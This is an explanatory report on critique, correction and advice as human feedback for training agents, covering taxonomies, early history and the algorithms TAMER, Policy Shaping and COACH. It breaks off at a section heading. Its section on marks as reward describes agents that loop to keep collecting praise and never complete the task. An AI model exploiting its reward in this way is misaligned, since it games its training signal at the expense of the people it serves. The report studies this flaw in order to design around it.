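# Critique and advice as human feedback for training AI agents

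## What are critique and advice?

Critique and advice are two forms of human feedback for training AI agents. A person watches what an agent does, or reads the record afterwards, and comments on it. The person might say that one action was wrong, that another should have been different, or what the agent should do next. A training method then uses these comments to change the agent's behavior. Researchers have taught game-playing agents, robots and language models this way, but it is not the usual way. Most human feedback for language models is a choice between two outputs, with no reason given. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name of the whole approach, to mean only learning from such choices.

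Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a trip to Vienna. She wants to fly on Friday 12 March, because her conference opens at nine on Saturday morning, and she needs a hotel for two nights. The agent, a language model that can search, click and pay, takes twelve steps. It reads the request, finds the conference address, searches for flights and opens a calendar of fares. At step 7 it picks the cheapest fare on the calendar, which is for Saturday the 13th. It then chooses a seat, books a hotel from the Saturday, pays, and sends her the itinerary, all without an error message.

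A person who wants to train the agent on this run could respond in several ways.

| Feedback | What the person gives | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Books the whole trip personally while the system records each step | How to do the task from start to finish |
| Score | "2 out of 10" for the run | How good the result is, on some scale |
| Preference label | "The other run was better", after seeing two attempts | Which of two results is better |
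| Critique | "Step 7 was wrong" | What the traveller asked for, and where the run departed from it |
| Correction | "At step 7 you should have chosen Friday the 12th" | The right action in that situation |
| Advice | Before step 7: "Choose Friday the 12th next." Or, as a rule: "If the request names a date, filter by it before comparing prices" | The right action before the agent acts, or a rule that holds across many trips |

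Judging what an agent did is usually easier than telling it what to do. As Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a person can evaluate an action without knowing how to solve the problem, by looking at the result and deciding whether the action was right. Someone who tells the agent what to do next typically has to know the correct action in advance, which takes more effort and a better understanding of the environment.

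That works best when a bad action has a visibly bad result, and step 7 doesn't have one. The airline's page accepts Saturday as well as Friday, so even a careful reviewer would approve the step if she hadn't read the traveller's request.

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such knowledge matters when the reviewer is itself an AI model. The reviewer checked every step that airline and retail customer-service agents took and critiqued each wrong one, and the researchers then trained the agents on the results. Normally the reviewer could see reference actions and grading criteria that showed what the task required, which the agents could not see. Removing this information lowered the trained agents' success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points, while replacing the reviewer's detailed instructions about what counts as a mistake with minimal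 ones lowered it by less than 3.

### The vocabulary of training

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. At each step it receives an observation, such as the page with the fare calendar, and responds with an action. The record of a run is its *trajectory*, which Zeng and colleagues write as

τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T, a_T, o_T₊₁)

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t, a_t is what it does, and T is the number of steps. For the Vienna trip T is 12 and the mistake is a₇.

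The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in a given situation. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, define it as a set of probabilities, where π(s, a) = Pr(a | s) is the chance of taking action a in situation s. An agent facing the fare calendar might choose the cheapest flight 70% of the time and the requested date 30% of the time, and training changes these probabilities.

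A *reward* is a number that grades an action or an outcome. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward over a run tends to rise. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. Rewards can be very sparse. The grader in Zeng and colleagues' experiments gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the whole Vienna run would receive a single 0.

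For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Metz and colleagues remark that defining a valid reward function is often as hard as solving the problem itself. The standard workaround is to train a second model, called a *reward model*, on human feedback to predict the reward a person would give. The reward model can then grade thousands of new bookings with no person present, and reinforcement learning can use its grades as the reward.

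To train a reward model, a system has to convert a person's feedback into numerical form. Metz and colleagues describe each piece of feedback as a target (the behaviour it concerns) and a value. "Step 7 was wrong" targets one action in one situation, with a value of, say, −1. "2 out of 10" targets the whole trajectory. A preference label targets two trajectories, and its value is "greater than" or "less than".

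Demonstrations and corrections both show the agent better behaviour, but a correction starts from something the agent did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as independent of any particular run, so a person could book the Vienna trip without seeing the agent's attempt. A correction takes a stretch of the agent's own trajectory, ξ, and adds a change Δξ such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. Researchers generally assume that a demonstration is the best behaviour in the person's judgement, whereas a correction only has to be an improvement. Moving the flight to Friday is a correction even if an earlier Friday flight would have suited the traveller better.

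### A taxonomy of advice

Najar and Chetouani reviewed how people have guided reinforcement learners and sorted the signals into a tree. At the root they put advice, which they define very broadly as anything a teacher can communicate to the learner "without executing the task". This definition covers almost everything except demonstrations.

The main division is between general and contextual advice. General advice makes sense on its own, so a teacher can supply it before training begins. It may state a constraint ("a flight must land before the event it is for") or give instructions, either as if-then rules or as a complete plan. The meaning of contextual advice depends partly on when the teacher gives it. "Not that one" is useless unless the system can tell which click the person was looking at. A teacher can give contextual advice while the agent is working or while replaying a recorded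 run, but each piece applies to a specific point in that run.

Guidance is contextual advice about future actions. The teacher may narrow the options ("the 11th or the 12th, nothing later") or name a single one, which Najar and Chetouani call a contextual instruction. An instruction can specify the next click, or it can set a larger goal, such as choosing the flight before looking at hotels, and leave the clicks to the agent.

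Feedback is contextual advice about past actions, and it is either evaluative or corrective. Evaluative feedback, which Najar and Chetouani also call "critique", grades what the agent did. The grade can be a number between −1 and 1, "correct" or "wrong", or a comment such as "Good!". Corrective feedback implies that the action was wrong and supplies the right one.

In this scheme, whether a remark is guidance or a correction depends on when the person makes it. The words "Friday the 12th" are guidance if she says them before step 7 and a correction if she says them after it. The learner should apply guidance to the page now open, and a correction to the page that was open when it made the mistake. If she corrects the agent at step 9, while it is looking at hotels, a system that attaches her remark to the hotel page will learn the wrong lesson.

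Preference labels fit the taxonomy less well. Najar and Chetouani class them as evaluative feedback, but a person who ranks two whole runs doesn't single out any action in either.

Metz and colleagues, drawing on a survey of 141 papers, classify feedback differently, and one of their main criteria is the person's intent. In their example, the owner of a household robot can evaluate it (she did not like how it cleaned the furniture), instruct it (use a different cleaner), or describe something it should know (wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner). They count corrections as instruction, alongside demonstrations and suggested actions, whereas Najar and Chetouani place them next to critique. Both placements are reasonable, since a person who corrects an agent is responding to a past action and also telling it what to do. Metz and colleagues also classify feedback by whether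 it concerns behaviour the person has observed or only imagined, and by whether it covers one step, a segment, a full run or the agent's behaviour in general.

### How usage varies

Researchers have not agreed on one set of terms. Najar and Chetouani found "advice" used for constraints, explanations, instructions, evaluations and, in rare cases, demonstrations. "Feedback" sometimes means evaluation and sometimes correction. Bignold and colleagues distinguish "evaluative advice" from "informative advice", so they treat critique as a kind of advice, as Najar and Chetouani do. Other researchers use "advice" only for telling the agent what to do. In Torrey and Taylor's *Teaching on a Budget*, for instance, a teacher advises a student by suggesting actions. A common division of the field into learning from advice, from critique and from demonstration also treats advice and critique as separate.

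From here on, this report uses the narrower usage because it is clearer. A *critique* is a judgement on a particular action or passage the agent has already produced. Pressing a "bad" button at step 7 is a critique, but a mark out of ten for the whole trip is only a score because it isn't tied to a particular step. A *correction* is a statement of what the agent should have done instead of an action it took. *Advice* is a statement of what to do next, or whenever a certain situation arises, so it includes both guidance and general instructions.

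A *written critique* is a critique in ordinary language, and people who write one rarely stop at the judgement. A reviewer of the Vienna run might put it like this:

> Step 7 is wrong. You took the cheapest fare, but it leaves on Saturday and she asked for Friday, because the conference opens on Saturday morning. You should have picked the 12th. When a request gives a date, check it before you look at prices.

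The first sentence is a critique in the strict sense. An explanation and a correction follow, and the last sentence is advice that would apply to any later trip. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives a smaller example of the same range. A teacher can mark a pupil's 18 + 17 = 25 as incorrect, supply the answer 35, or say "you forgot to carry over the tens term". Only the remark about carrying identifies the faulty procedure, so it also applies to later sums.

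Researchers often separate these parts of a comment to study each one on its own. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer labels each step correct or incorrect and, for incorrect steps, writes a critique and a corrected action in separate fields. Researchers can then train one agent on the critiques and another on the corrected actions alone.

### Early history

The idea of teaching a machine by talking to it is about as old as the field of AI. Turing (1950) imagined a "child machine" that would tend to repeat whatever it had done just before a reward and avoid whatever it had done just before a punishment. He thought this could be only part of the teaching, because the number of rewards and punishments limited how much the pupil could learn from them. For example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing might receive a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore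 wanted additional "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give orders in some language, and he expected them to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required. He also suggested that a machine might be taught English the way a child is, with things "pointed out and named".

In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. Existing programs could learn, but only in ways their programmers had anticipated. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for instance, adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, and McCarthy saw no prospect of such a scheme discovering an abstract principle of the game. He argued that before it can learn something, a program must be capable of being told it. He also noticed that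 people instruct machines mostly with commands, but instruct each other mostly by describing the situation, with a few commands to state what they want. For example, a listener with some common sense can work out when to fly from the statement "The conference opens on Saturday morning".

Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues developed the proposal into a general framework, which Najar and Chetouani summarise in five steps:

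1. The system requests or receives the advice.
2. It converts the advice into an internal representation.
3. It converts that representation into a form it can use, a step known as operationalization.
4. It integrates the result into what it already knows.
5. It judges the value of the advice.

Even sound advice can be hard to operationalize. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, took an example from the card game Hearts, the advice not to lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left. No player can follow this as stated, because players cannot see their opponents' cards. Mostow's program, BAR, rewrote such advice step by step into a procedure that a player could carry out, even if the procedure was only a rule of thumb. Different sequences of rewrites could turn the same advice into very different procedures. The booking agent likewise cannot follow "Make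 sure she arrives rested" as stated, because it cannot search for flights by how rested the passenger will be. Integration can also be hard, because new advice can contradict the system's existing knowledge or rules, as the Cardiff University lecture notes *Automated Advice Taking* point out. For example, an agent with a standing rule to take the cheapest fare needs a way to decide what to do when the traveller asks for a date that costs more.

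In reinforcement learning, the last three steps often merge into one process, which Najar and Chetouani call shaping. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) describes an early system of this sort. A person watched the learner and occasionally made suggestions, which the learner refined using the rewards it later received. Good advice raised the learner's expected reward no matter when in training it came.

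## How does an agent learn from actions marked good or bad?

In the simplest form of critique, a person watches the agent and presses one key when an action looks right and another when it looks wrong, without giving a reason. Most systems record these as +1 and −1. How that number should change the policy is less clear, and researchers have built algorithms on three different answers.

TAMER trains a model to predict the person's marks, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest prediction. Policy Shaping treats the marks as evidence about which action is right, given by a teacher who is sometimes wrong. COACH treats a mark as a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. None of the three takes the obvious approach of using the marks as reward and maximising their total with reinforcement learning. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic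 Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the main theoretical contribution of this family of methods is recognising that human feedback differs from ordinary reward.

### Why marks make a poor reward

Suppose the booking agent learns from marks alone. The person gives +1 when it selects the Friday flight and +1 when it pays, which ends the run. Going back from the selected flight to the fare calendar earns nothing. After selecting the flight, the agent can pay and get one more point, or it can go back and select the same flight again for one more point. Going back keeps the run open, so the agent can repeat the loop. The policy with the highest total selects the Friday flight forever and never buys a ticket.

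Knox and Stone (2012) call this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. It arises only when the agent can return to an earlier situation and the person's marks around the loop add up to more than zero. Of 46 people who had trained agents in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

The loop's value to the agent depends on the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so all future marks count equally at γ = 1 and only the next one counts at γ = 0. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), which is 50 at γ = 0.99, while a person's +1 for reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

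Knox and Stone tested this with marks from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley in the standard Mountain Car task. They fitted a model to each person's marks and used it as the reward for a reinforcement learner over 4,000 attempts, at a range of discount factors (γ). The car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed, the worst possible result, with all 19 models at γ = 1 and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. The failing cars collected more predicted reward than the successful ones, so the learner was maximizing its reward well and the reward itself caused the failures.

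These 19 people had trained agents that considered only the next mark, and they might have marked differently if they had watched a car going round in circles. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people trained a robot in a small maze, each with a discount factor, γ, fixed from the start. Success still fell as γ rose. Of the 42 people, 35 gave marks that added up to a net gain around at least one loop, including some who had punished more than they praised.

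Setting γ to 0 removes the incentive to loop. After selecting the flight, the booking agent compares a mark of 1 for paying with 0 for going back, and pays. But an agent that considers only the next mark has no reason to look for another route to the goal if the usual one is blocked, and it can't discover a better route than the person knows. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, found that people's bias towards praise could also cause loops in tasks that continue indefinitely, when the agent updated its estimates for nearby situations more often than for distant ones.

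People sometimes give marks that an agent can exploit because they use rewards mainly to signal which actions are correct, according to Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. They use the example of an owner who gives her dog a biscuit for every step along the garden path towards the house. A dog that takes the biscuit to mean "that was the right way" learns the route, but one that simply wants biscuits walks back and forth along the path and never goes in. In their first experiment, 39 people responded to single moves by cartoon dogs on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. The responses of 36 of them contained at least one loop that a dog seeking treats would gain by repeating. People in later experiments also used rewards mainly as signals, even though they were training learners that reacted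 to their feedback.

Using marks as reward sometimes works. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites work in which an agent performed very well on difficult visual tasks with a person's live scores as its reward. Whether a loop appears depends on the task and the person, so a designer who uses marks this way has to check for one.

### TAMER: predicting the mark

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). TAMER uses γ = 0 because, Knox and Stone argue, the person has already thought about the future. Someone marks the Saturday fare as wrong because she foresees that the traveller will miss the opening of the conference. The agent only has to learn which actions the person approves of, which is an ordinary prediction problem. It doesn't have to discover the missed opening and trace it back to step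 7.

Call the predicted mark Ĥ(s, a), where s is the situation and a is the action. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It checks whether the person has given a mark since the last step.
2. If so, it subtracts its prediction from the mark and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If not, it leaves the model alone, because the person may have stopped paying attention.
3. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for every available action and takes the one with the highest value.

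The predictions only need to rank the actions correctly. The agent also doesn't need to try actions at random. If it first predicts 0.2 for the cheapest fare and 0 for the Friday fare, it picks the cheapest. A few bad marks lower that prediction below 0, and the agent switches to the Friday fare. Knox and Stone found that switching in this way was enough exploration in their experiments, but it wouldn't be if the person didn't know about the best action.

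Matching a mark to the right action is harder. In Mountain Car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has started another action by the time a person presses a key. TAMER divides each mark among recent actions according to the probability that the person was judging each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that all reaction times between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a mark arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

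Nine people, some with no programming experience, used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 66 lines. The best of the comparable methods that learned without a teacher cleared 5 lines at that point and reached its peak of 50 after 120 games. But other methods that search directly for a good policy cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games of practice. The TAMER trainers had mostly stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. In Mountain Car, 19 trainers produced agents that beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five attempts, after which the two performed about equally.

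TAMER therefore learns a decent policy quickly, but the policy can only get as good as what the person can teach. It also relies on the person marking the same behavior the same way throughout training. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers don't do this, since they probably expect more for the same praise as the agent gets better, but had not tested it.

### Policy Shaping: weighing the marks as evidence

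If marks were always right, as *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out, the agent could simply keep the actions that the person approved and drop the others. People make mistakes, however, and press the wrong key. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, deal with this by giving the teacher a reliability, C, which is the probability that a mark is correct. Let d be the number of good marks on an action minus the number of bad ones. The probability that the action is right is then

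P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, starting from even odds. If C = 0.8, a right action gets a good mark 80% of the time and a wrong action gets one 20% of the time, so each good mark multiplies the odds that the action is right by 4. Two good marks make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A bad mark cancels a good one. If C = 0.5, the person's marks are no more informative than coin tosses, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many she gives.

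The formula considers each action separately. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that every situation has exactly one right action, so evidence against one action counts in favour of the others. Suppose the calendar shows three fares, each with a probability of one third. One bad mark on the Saturday fare, from a teacher with C = 0.8, lowers that fare's probability to 0.11 and raises the other two to 0.44 each.

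Unlike TAMER, the agent also learns from a reward supplied by its environment. It combines the two sources by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if the agent has only its own experience, it might choose the cheapest fare 70% of the time and the requested date 30%. The person has given the cheapest fare two bad marks, which convert to a probability of 0.06, and the requested date two good marks, which convert to 0.94. The products are about 0.04 and 0.28, so the agent chooses the requested date 87% of the time. Where the person has given no marks, the agent uses only its own experience.

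This avoids having to decide how many points "right" is worth. A system that converts marks into reward must choose a number, and the best one varies with the task and the teacher. In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues report that they had to keep the value at 1 in Frogger, a game about crossing a road, because otherwise the agent could get stuck in endless loops whenever the marks were imperfect. Pac-Man didn't have this problem, since the ghost chased the agent out of any loop.

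The researchers tested Policy Shaping on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated teacher so that they could control how often it marked actions and how often the marks were correct. They measured each method's gain over a learner with no teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With a correct mark after every action, Policy Shaping gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while a learner that added the marks to its reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. When only 55% of the marks were correct, the learner that added marks to its reward did worse in Pac-Man than with no teacher (−0.47), while Policy Shaping did about as well as with no teacher (−0.01). In a more realistic case, with marks on half of the actions and 80% of them correct, Policy Shaping gained more than the other learner in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17).

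The simulated tests also gave Policy Shaping the true value of C, which nobody knows for a real person. When Griffith and colleagues set C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time, most of the benefit disappeared. Setting it too high helped slightly in these games, but they warn that doing so can lock the agent into a poor policy if marks are rare.

Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method on marks from 26 volunteers and set C to 0.7 for all of them. They expected people to do worse than a simulated teacher that knew a winning strategy. People did better. On one Pac-Man board the agents averaged 462 points over 1,000 games of learning with human marks, 444 with the simulated teacher's and 426 with none. On the other board the scores were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and marked every departure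 from it as bad, including moves that would have won the game by another route. The volunteers accepted several good strategies. (In a different user study, which *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes, telling the agent what to do worked better than critique.)

The formula assumes that every mark is independent evidence, which is doubtful even for careful teachers. Someone who misjudges an action once will probably misjudge it again, as Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge. If the second good mark comes from the same misunderstanding as the first, the probability should stay at 0.80 instead of rising to 0.94.

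The formula also ignores how the agent was behaving when the person gave the mark. This did little harm in the test with volunteers, because they all marked the same videos of games that the experimenters had played. It may matter more when a person trains a live agent, whose behavior changes during training.

### COACH: comparing the action with the agent's habits

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people mark the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before. People online were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green ones, but the dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. In the first two attempts, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that avoided them but took a detour, and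 some saw a good dog that took the best route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour.

The participants marked each step on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the detour received an average of +9.8 for the dog that had been bad, −18.3 for the dog that had taken the detour all along, and −10.8 for the dog that had been good. So whether people praised or punished the step depended on what they had come to expect from the dog.

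COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", builds this into the learning rule. It interprets a mark as an *advantage*, which reinforcement learning defines as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then carries on as usual, and V(s) is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose that a trip is worth 0 to the traveller if she flies on Saturday the 13th, 10 if she flies on Friday the 12th, and 6 if she flies on Thursday the 11th, which gets her there in time but costs an extra night in a hotel. The mark for each choice then depends on what the agent tends to do:

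| The agent's habit | V | Mark for Saturday | Mark for Thursday | Mark for Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always Saturday | 0 | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Saturday 70%, Friday 30% | 3 | −3 | +3 | +7 |
| Nearly always Friday | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

A person who judges actions against an agent's current behavior will praise it for booking Thursday if it usually books Saturday, but will mark Thursday as bad once the agent has learned to book Friday, the best day. The praise for Friday also shrinks, from 10 to 0, as the agent comes to choose it every time. This is convenient for the person, who can stop marking an action once the agent has mastered it. But a learner that treats the marks as reward will wrongly conclude from the fading praise that Friday has become a worse choice.

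COACH changes the policy directly. After the agent takes action a in situation s and receives a mark f, it adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make it more likely, and α sets the size of the step. A good mark makes the action more likely, a bad mark makes it less likely, and no mark changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from gaining an edge merely because the person has more chances to mark them. If the marks really are advantages, this rule leads to a policy that no small change would improve, though a quite different policy might still be better.

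MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer marked its actions with a game controller. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or backing away from it, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but kept forgetting what it had learned earlier, and it failed to learn the two that the trainer taught in stages.

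They then constructed a case to show why. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see a ball, and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay with a rapid burst of good marks, and later taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it with a single good mark, it drove forward. This happened because TAMER predicts the size of the mark each action will get and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the burst had added up to 10 and driving forward had a predicted mark of 3, a single mark of 1 would pull the prediction for staying down towards 1, and the robot would move once that prediction fell below 3. Under COACH, any good mark for staying makes staying more likely.

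The only trainer in the robot trials was a co-author of the paper who knew which teaching strategies COACH was designed to exploit. The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. A dog that repeats its usual detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have judged it partly against the behavior they wanted.

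*Pref-GUIDE* also handles shifting standards. It collects live scores, compares only those that a person gave within a short time of each other, and turns the comparisons into preference labels. A score of 0.6 now may mean something different from a 0.6 an hour ago, but two scores given a few seconds apart probably reflect the same standard.

### Marks on a recorded run

All of these methods can work with a person who reacts as the agent acts. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) let people give feedback at their own pace. Their agent controlled five soldiers fighting five enemies in Wargus, a strategy game that moves too fast for people to mark actions live and in which the soldiers are too hard to control for a good demonstration. The user scrolled back and forth through a recording of a battle and could mark any action at any moment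 as good or bad, including actions the agent could have taken but didn't. Marking one of those as good amounts to a correction, since it tells the agent what it should have done.

The agent alternated between these critique sessions and practice, in which it fought battles by itself and learned from a reward based on damage done and received. To learn from both, it needed a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the policy disagrees with the marks, which training tries to reduce. The researchers derived it for a single situation as follows.

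Assume that there is a set of actions the user would accept as equally good. The agent doesn't have to pick any particular one of them, so what matters is the probability that its choice falls somewhere in the set. If the user listed the whole set, this would be the sum of the policy's probabilities for those actions. But users mark an action or two and move on. Judah and colleagues therefore assign each action a probability of belonging to the set:

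- 1 − e₁ if the user marked it good, where e₁ is the chance that a good mark is a mistake
- e₂ if the user marked it bad, where e₂ is the chance that a bad mark is a mistake
- d₀ if the user didn't mark it, where d₀ is the chance that an unmarked action is acceptable

Let P(good), P(bad) and P(unmarked) be the policy's total probability for each kind of action. The expected probability of an acceptable choice is

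(1 − e₁) P(good) + e₂ P(bad) + d₀ P(unmarked)

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, P(unmarked) equals 1 − P(good) − P(bad). Substituting this and taking minus the natural logarithm gives the loss:

L = −log [d₀ + (1 − e₁ − d₀) P(good) + (e₂ − d₀) P(bad)]

The total loss is the sum over all the situations that the user marked. With ten possible actions, as each soldier had, the user could have any of 1,024 sets of actions in mind, but the average over all of them can be computed from only one probability per action.

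Judah and colleagues assumed in their experiments that users made no mistakes (e₁ = e₂ = 0) and that an unmarked action was as likely to be acceptable as not (d₀ = 0.5). The expression in brackets then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 P(good) − 0.5 P(bad). Suppose a user marks the Friday flight good and the Saturday flight bad, and the agent chooses them with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. The expression equals 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.25, and the loss is 1.39. If training swaps the two probabilities, the expression equals 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.75 and the loss drops to 0.29.

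The agent doesn't treat other flights as wrong just because the user left them unmarked. If it stops choosing Saturday and moves all of that probability to unmarked flights, the loss still falls from 1.39 to 0.60. The error rates matter most when the user is wrong. With e₂ = 0, an agent that is certain to take an action marked bad has an infinite loss, so one mistaken click can have a very large effect on the policy. With e₂ = 0.1, the loss can't exceed 2.30.

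During practice the agent looks for a policy that maximises

λ × (estimated reward) − (1 − λ) × L

where λ sets the balance between its own experience and the marks. At λ = 1 it ignores the marks, and at λ = 0 it ignores practice. No single value suited every user, so the system tried eleven, ran the resulting policies in the game and kept the one that earned the most. This protects the agent to some extent against a bad teacher, whose marks lose influence if following them loses battles.

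Ten people who had never used the system took part in the study, and four of them had no background in computer science. Each person trained one agent from marks alone for 30 minutes and another from marks and practice for 60 minutes, on two maps of similar difficulty. The score was the winning side's remaining health, in hit points, counted as negative if the agent lost.

An agent that learned by reinforcement learning alone scored −7.4 on the first map and 12.1 on the second after 500 practice battles, which took much longer than the users had. The users were novices who gave a few dozen marks each, and most of their agents scored higher. On the first map, nine of the ten users' agents scored at least 0, and seven scored at least 50. On the second map, every user's agent scored at least 50, with or without practice.

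The number of marks a user gave did not determine how well the agent performed. Judah and colleagues took the marks of the best and the worst user on each map and retrained agents on them under controlled conditions. On the first map, one user had given 33 marks and the other 115. Without any practice, the agent trained on 33 marks scored 160, while the one trained on 115 scored −96, a clear defeat. After 100 practice battles, the scores were 161 and 93. An agent trained on half of the smaller set, about 16 marks, scored 99 after the same amount of practice. For the user with 115 marks, going from half of them to three quarters made the unpractised agent worse, possibly because some of the added marks were mistaken. These two users were chosen as extremes, and on the second map the agent trained on more marks (91 against 36) did better.

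Practice helped in all of these controlled runs, and it kept the agent with 115 marks from losing. In the live study, however, people trained slightly better agents without it. Nine of the ten agents trained on marks alone scored at least 50 and six reached 80, compared with eight and four of the ten that also practised.

Judah and colleagues suggest several reasons, based on a questionnaire and on watching the users. Each practice stage kept the user waiting for three to seven minutes. Without practice stages, people saw the effect of their marks almost at once, and most gave nearly twice as many. The practice stages were also short, at ten battles each, and the agent sometimes came back playing badly, as if it had ignored the user's feedback. This frustrated people and probably made their later marks worse. Outside a study, a user could leave the agent to practice for a few hours before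 checking on it again.

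## How does an agent learn from being told what to do?

A bad mark at step 7 shows the booking agent that the Saturday fare was wrong. "Choose Friday the 12th" also shows it which fare was right, so the agent needs one remark instead of several to find the right fare among thirty. But an instruction is harder to use, because the agent has to connect the words to actions it can take, and decide where else they apply and when to stop following them. Researchers have written advice into the network that estimates rewards, stored it as a list of orders that override the policy, and used it to produce examples for the policy to imitate.

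### Rules

In Maclin and Shavlik's system, the person wrote advice in a simple programming language. Lecture notes from Kansas State University (2000) reproduce a sample for an agent in a video game. Under one rule, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. Another rule applies when the agent is surrounded. If it can push east and an enemy is near, it should keep pushing and moving east until it can't push any further.

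The agent used a neural network to estimate how much reward each action would bring. A compiler translated terms such as "near" into a form the network could use, and the program then installed the rules in the network. Each rule then contributed to the agent's estimates, and ordinary reinforcement learning could adjust it. Maclin and Shavlik found that adding more rules later brought further gains.

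Few people can write advice in a programming language, and most don't think in exact conditions. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a Mario Bros. game. None of them gave a number for a distance, position or speed. They talked about objects, giving advice such as to jump on enemies and over chasms.

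The researchers therefore tied each piece of advice to a kind of object and let the agent discover where the advice worked. If the advice is to jump right for coins, Mario does so the first 25 times he sees a coin to the northeast, and the first 25 times he sees one to the southwest, where jumping right is useless. Each attempt updates the agent's estimate of the reward for jumping right when a coin is in that position. After 25 attempts the advice expires for that position, and the agent relies on its estimates.

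To make the agent follow advice at first, the program gives an advised action a value of 2,000, far more than any reward in the game. An action that the person has warned against gets −2,000. When several objects are in view, the agent adds up the values. Suppose someone advises walking right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and warns against walking left for coins and walking right into enemies. With a coin and an enemy both in view, Krening and colleagues' example works out like this:

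| Action | Starting value (coin + enemy) | Learned value (coin + enemy) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Walk right | 2,000 − 2,000 = 0 | 10 − 50 = −40 |
| Walk left | −2,000 + 0 = −2,000 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

The agent jumps right both before and after learning, but the other two actions change places. The person gave no hint that missing a coin matters much less than walking into an enemy, so the agent had to learn this from the rewards.

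The program also used software that classifies text as positive or negative to sort sentences into advice and warnings. In people's free explanations, only 47% of the sentences that the software labelled negative were warnings. People often justify advice by mentioning what will go wrong otherwise, which makes it sound negative. Krening and colleagues raised the overall accuracy to about 85%. Because advice expires, a misread sentence makes the agent play badly only temporarily.

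### Orders that take effect at once

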